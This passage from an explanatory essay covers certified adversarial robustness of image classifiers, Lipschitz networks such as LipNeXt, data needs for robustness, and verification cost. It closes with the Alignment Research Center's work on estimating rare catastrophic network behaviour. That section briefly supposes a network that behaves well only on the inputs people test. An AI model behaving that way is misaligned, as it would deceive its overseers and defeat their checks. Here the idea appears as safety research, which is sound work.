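| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 54.3 | 35.4 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 40.1 | 28.2 |

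The guarantee hardly reduces accuracy on digits but reduces it a lot on photographs, where two years of work raised certified accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Only part of this loss comes from making the network provable. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller limit, adversarial training reached 88.7% accuracy, less than three points below ordinary training. Making the network provable with MTL-IBP lowered accuracy by another ten points. The difference in robustness was smaller, at eight points. The adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 72.4% of images, while the verifier proved the MTL-IBP network robust on 64.4%. This difference probably overstates the loss, since a stronger attack might defeat the adversarially trained network on more images.

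Without certified training, proofs mostly fail. Mao and colleagues tried a small sample of ten images on each adversarially trained network, allowing 1,000 seconds per image, and proved none of them robust. De Palma tried 500 images and proved 1.2% of them robust on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

Certified training needs little more computation than adversarial training. If an ordinary training step takes time T, an IBP step takes 2T, because it computes both ends of every interval. Adversarial training with M search steps takes (M + 1)T, and MTL-IBP takes (M + 2)T. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller limit, training with MTL-IBP took ten hours on one graphics processor, compared with about eight for adversarial training. Verifying the 10,000 test images then took 75 hours.

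The loss persists on larger datasets. De Palma used a different form of distillation on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The provable network reached 28.6% accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy, while its adversarially trained teacher reached 40.3% accuracy.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

A designer can also build a limit on sensitivity into the network. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a classifier's two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6. If L is 1, no change to the image smaller than

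(3.0 − 1.6)/(√2 × 1) ≈ 0.99

can alter the answer. Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The proof takes a single run of the network, with no search.

Finding a small L is difficult. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a valid bound, but ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no input ever makes all ten do so. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to require a lot of computation, which discouraged large networks.

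In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced this overhead to at most five extra matrix multiplications per update and trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. The table compares these networks with two earlier designs, all trained without generated images. Each pair of percentages gives accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass through the data | Limit 36/255 | Limit 1 |
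|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6, 35.0 | 18.8, 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3, 37.6 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9, 40.3 | 40.2, 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0, 41.2 | 41.0, 22.4 |

Provable networks therefore also improve with size. In tests on 400 of the classes, with a limit of 1, each doubling of the network's width roughly quadrupled its parameters and raised certified accuracy by three to four points. Overall accuracy rose faster, so the gap between overall and certified accuracy widened from 17.6 points for the narrowest network to 21.7 for the widest. The share of correct answers that were certified stayed almost the same, at 57% and 58%. Extra depth stopped helping after about 64 layers.

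A limit of 1 is still a modest requirement. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, alters each value by less than one brightness step, although the limit also allows one value to change from black to white.

Which built-in restriction loses less depends on the specification. When each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8/255, SortNet, a specially designed Lipschitz network, has a certified accuracy of 40.4%, compared with 35.8% for AD-CERT. When the limit is 2/255, SortNet reaches 56.9% and AD-CERT reaches 65.1%.

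### Why robustness can need more data

Some of the lost accuracy may come from a shortage of training examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one.

In their model, each example is a list of d numbers. A hidden pattern θ has entries of typical size 1. Examples of one class are θ plus random noise, and examples of the other are −θ plus noise. The noise in each entry is of order d^(1/4), which for 10,000 numbers is about 10, if one leaves out constants. The argument then runs as follows:

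1. A learner can use a single labelled example as its estimate of θ. The estimate is very noisy, but to classify a new example the learner adds up 10,000 products, and most of the noise cancels. One example is therefore enough for 99% accuracy.
2. An attacker who can change every entry by ε chooses the direction of each change to match the noise in the learner's estimate. The errors now add up instead of cancelling.
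3. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the estimate by √n. To bring it down from 10 to about 1, the learner needs 100 examples, which is √d.

In general, a robust learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. This lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, whether or not anyone proves that the result is robust. The extra examples are therefore needed to meet the specification, not to verify it.

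The right built-in structure can remove the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every number is either −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to −1 or 1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any small change. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or white, and rounding them greatly reduced the number of images needed. This also helps explain why so little efficiency is lost when guaranteeing robustness on digits. Rounding would destroy information in a photograph, which contains many intermediate shades.

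*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) later showed that, in the same model, a learner needs only one labelled example if it also has enough unlabelled ones. This reduces the number of labels needed, but not the total number of examples.

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained image generators on the original training set alone and used the generated images as extra training data. This closed much of the gap to networks trained with additional real images. Even random, unrecognizable images helped. A generator trained on the same photographs adds no new observations, so earlier training methods must have left some of the information in the data unused.

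Generated images also help with provable robustness. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that they raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 9.2% to 17.3% on CIFAR-100. According to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on making the decision boundary robust. Training on generated images alone made the results worse.

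Large networks seem to need this extra data most. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose but certified accuracy at their largest limit fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Training the larger network with generated images raised its certified accuracy to 54.9%. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7% certified accuracy at the smaller limit, slightly above a LipNeXt network that had about 12 times as many parameters but was trained without generated images. Generating the extra images and training on them takes computation but requires no new photographs.

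### Testing the bitter lesson

If Sutton's "bitter lesson" applies here, general methods should overtake methods that rely on built-in knowledge as computation grows, and restrictions that help on small tasks should hurt on large ones.

LipNeXt partly supports this. Most earlier networks of its kind used convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position and so build in the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears. LipNeXt replaces them with simple shifts between neighbouring positions and large learned matrices, and it improves as it grows. But it keeps the limit on sensitivity, because the proof depends on it. An unrestricted network may be more accurate, but more computation in training will not give it a certificate. The lesson therefore applies to knowledge about the task, which a network can learn from data, but not to a restriction that makes a proof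 possible.

Results on the smaller tasks described earlier are also mixed. In StarCraft II, the advantage of attention shrank in larger networks, and suitably trained networks caught up with programs on several tests of transfer. But in the Taxi task, DOORMAX's advantage over a less structured learner grew from threefold to 24-fold on the larger grid. Computation can replace built-in knowledge when simulated experience is plentiful, but it helps a physical robot less.

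Built-in symmetry shows why one should measure data and computation separately. Suppose a camera photographs machine parts that may lie in any of four orientations, each a quarter turn from the next. A network with this symmetry built in treats all four as the same, so 1,000 labelled photographs cover 4,000 views. An ordinary network needs no more photographs if the developer adds rotated copies, but each pass through the data then takes four times as many training steps. The symmetric network no longer has an advantage in data, but it may still need less computation, depending on how fast its special layers run.

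The symmetric network is still easier to verify, because a robustness proof for a part in one orientation covers all four. The ordinary network has only learned to treat the orientations alike, perhaps imperfectly, so a verifier has to check each one.

Symmetry can also be wrong for the task. LipNeXt's shifts wrap around the edges of the image, so they treat every position alike. Hu and colleagues got better results when they also gave the network information about position, which breaks the symmetry but does not affect the proof.

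### Proofs after training

Certified training shortens proofs, but more accurate networks tend to need longer ones. Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers, IBP, CROWN-IBP and MN-BAB, at a limit of 2/255. CROWN-IBP tracks some relations between neurons that IBP discards, and MN-BAB adds branch and bound. The table gives the percentage of images each verifier certified.

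| Trained with | Accuracy | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BAB | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| SABR, which uses smaller intervals | 77.9 | 12.1 | 44.8 | 63.6 | 65.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 0.6 | 23.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 |

The network trained with IBP was 11 points less accurate than the one trained with MTL-IBP, but a quick calculation can prove almost all of its robustness. The same calculation proves almost nothing about the MTL-IBP network's robustness, so the verifier has to search. A developer who wants a guarantee can therefore either accept lower accuracy or use more computation after training.

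In the two-neuron example, a tighter bound requires a longer proof. The highest possible score is 1.5. If IBP divides the range of x into 2 equal pieces, it gives an upper bound of 2.5. With 20 pieces the bound is 1.6, and with 200 it is 1.51, so each further digit of precision takes ten times as much work. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and cutting the range of each in half would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

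A compact proof avoids most of these cases by using a fact about how the network works. Above x = 0, the two neurons rise at the same rate and cancel, so the score is exactly 1.5. Proving this takes one line, but only after somebody notices the cancellation.

One way to make such facts easier to find is to train networks that people can read. In 2025 OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, which are language models in which most of the weights are zero. These models are less capable and take more compute to train, but their circuits are small enough for people to follow.

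Even when people understand a circuit, proving that the network meets its specification requires a bound on the effect of everything outside the circuit, for every input the specification covers. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 2 points, and 10,000 connections outside it can each change that lead by up to 0.001. In the worst case they remove 10 points, so the proof fails. If only 100 such connections remain, they can remove at most 0.1 points, and the proof succeeds. Sparsity can therefore make a network easier to verify as well as easier to understand.

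### Estimating instead of proving

The worst case in that example is very unlikely. If the 10,000 small effects were independent and equally likely to help or harm, their total would typically be about 0.1 points. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such assumptions to estimate how often a network does something catastrophic.

The usual way to estimate the probability of an event is to run the network on random inputs, but this fails when the event is too rare to appear in the sample. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe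 would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that receives the weights and a short explanation of their structure. Given enough time for k runs of the network, its average squared error should be no larger than

(variance of the output)/k,

which is the error from k random samples. For an event with a probability of 1% and 10,000 runs, that is a typical error of 0.1 percentage points. ARC asks only for equal performance in general because some networks have no useful structure, and expects to do much better on trained ones.

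The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that has no formal definition yet. Roughly, it must never assume that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose it runs a network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. If its explanation predicts an average of 0 and doesn't account for these outputs, it must estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampler would estimate 1. This rule is meant to protect against a network that behaves well only on the inputs people test.

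Finding the explanation also takes computation. In one version of the conjecture, a second algorithm builds it during training and takes about as long as the training, so total computation would roughly double. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

Even if the conjecture is true, the result is an estimate, not a proof. The error bound is an average over many cases, and an assumption of independence may be false. If the three conditions in the example always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. A verified bound cannot fail this way as long as its assumptions hold.

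In early experiments on language models, the best results came from importance sampling, which draws inputs that make an event more likely and then corrects for having done so. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on transformers with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word first, for words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the models' internal activations split the activations into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which produced many more cases to examine. It beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

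ARC then turned to simpler networks. For multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of network) with random weights, it has an estimator that is more efficient than sampling. The estimator calculates averages, correlations and similar statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that such statistics can miss. In a later overview of its research, ARC reports that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
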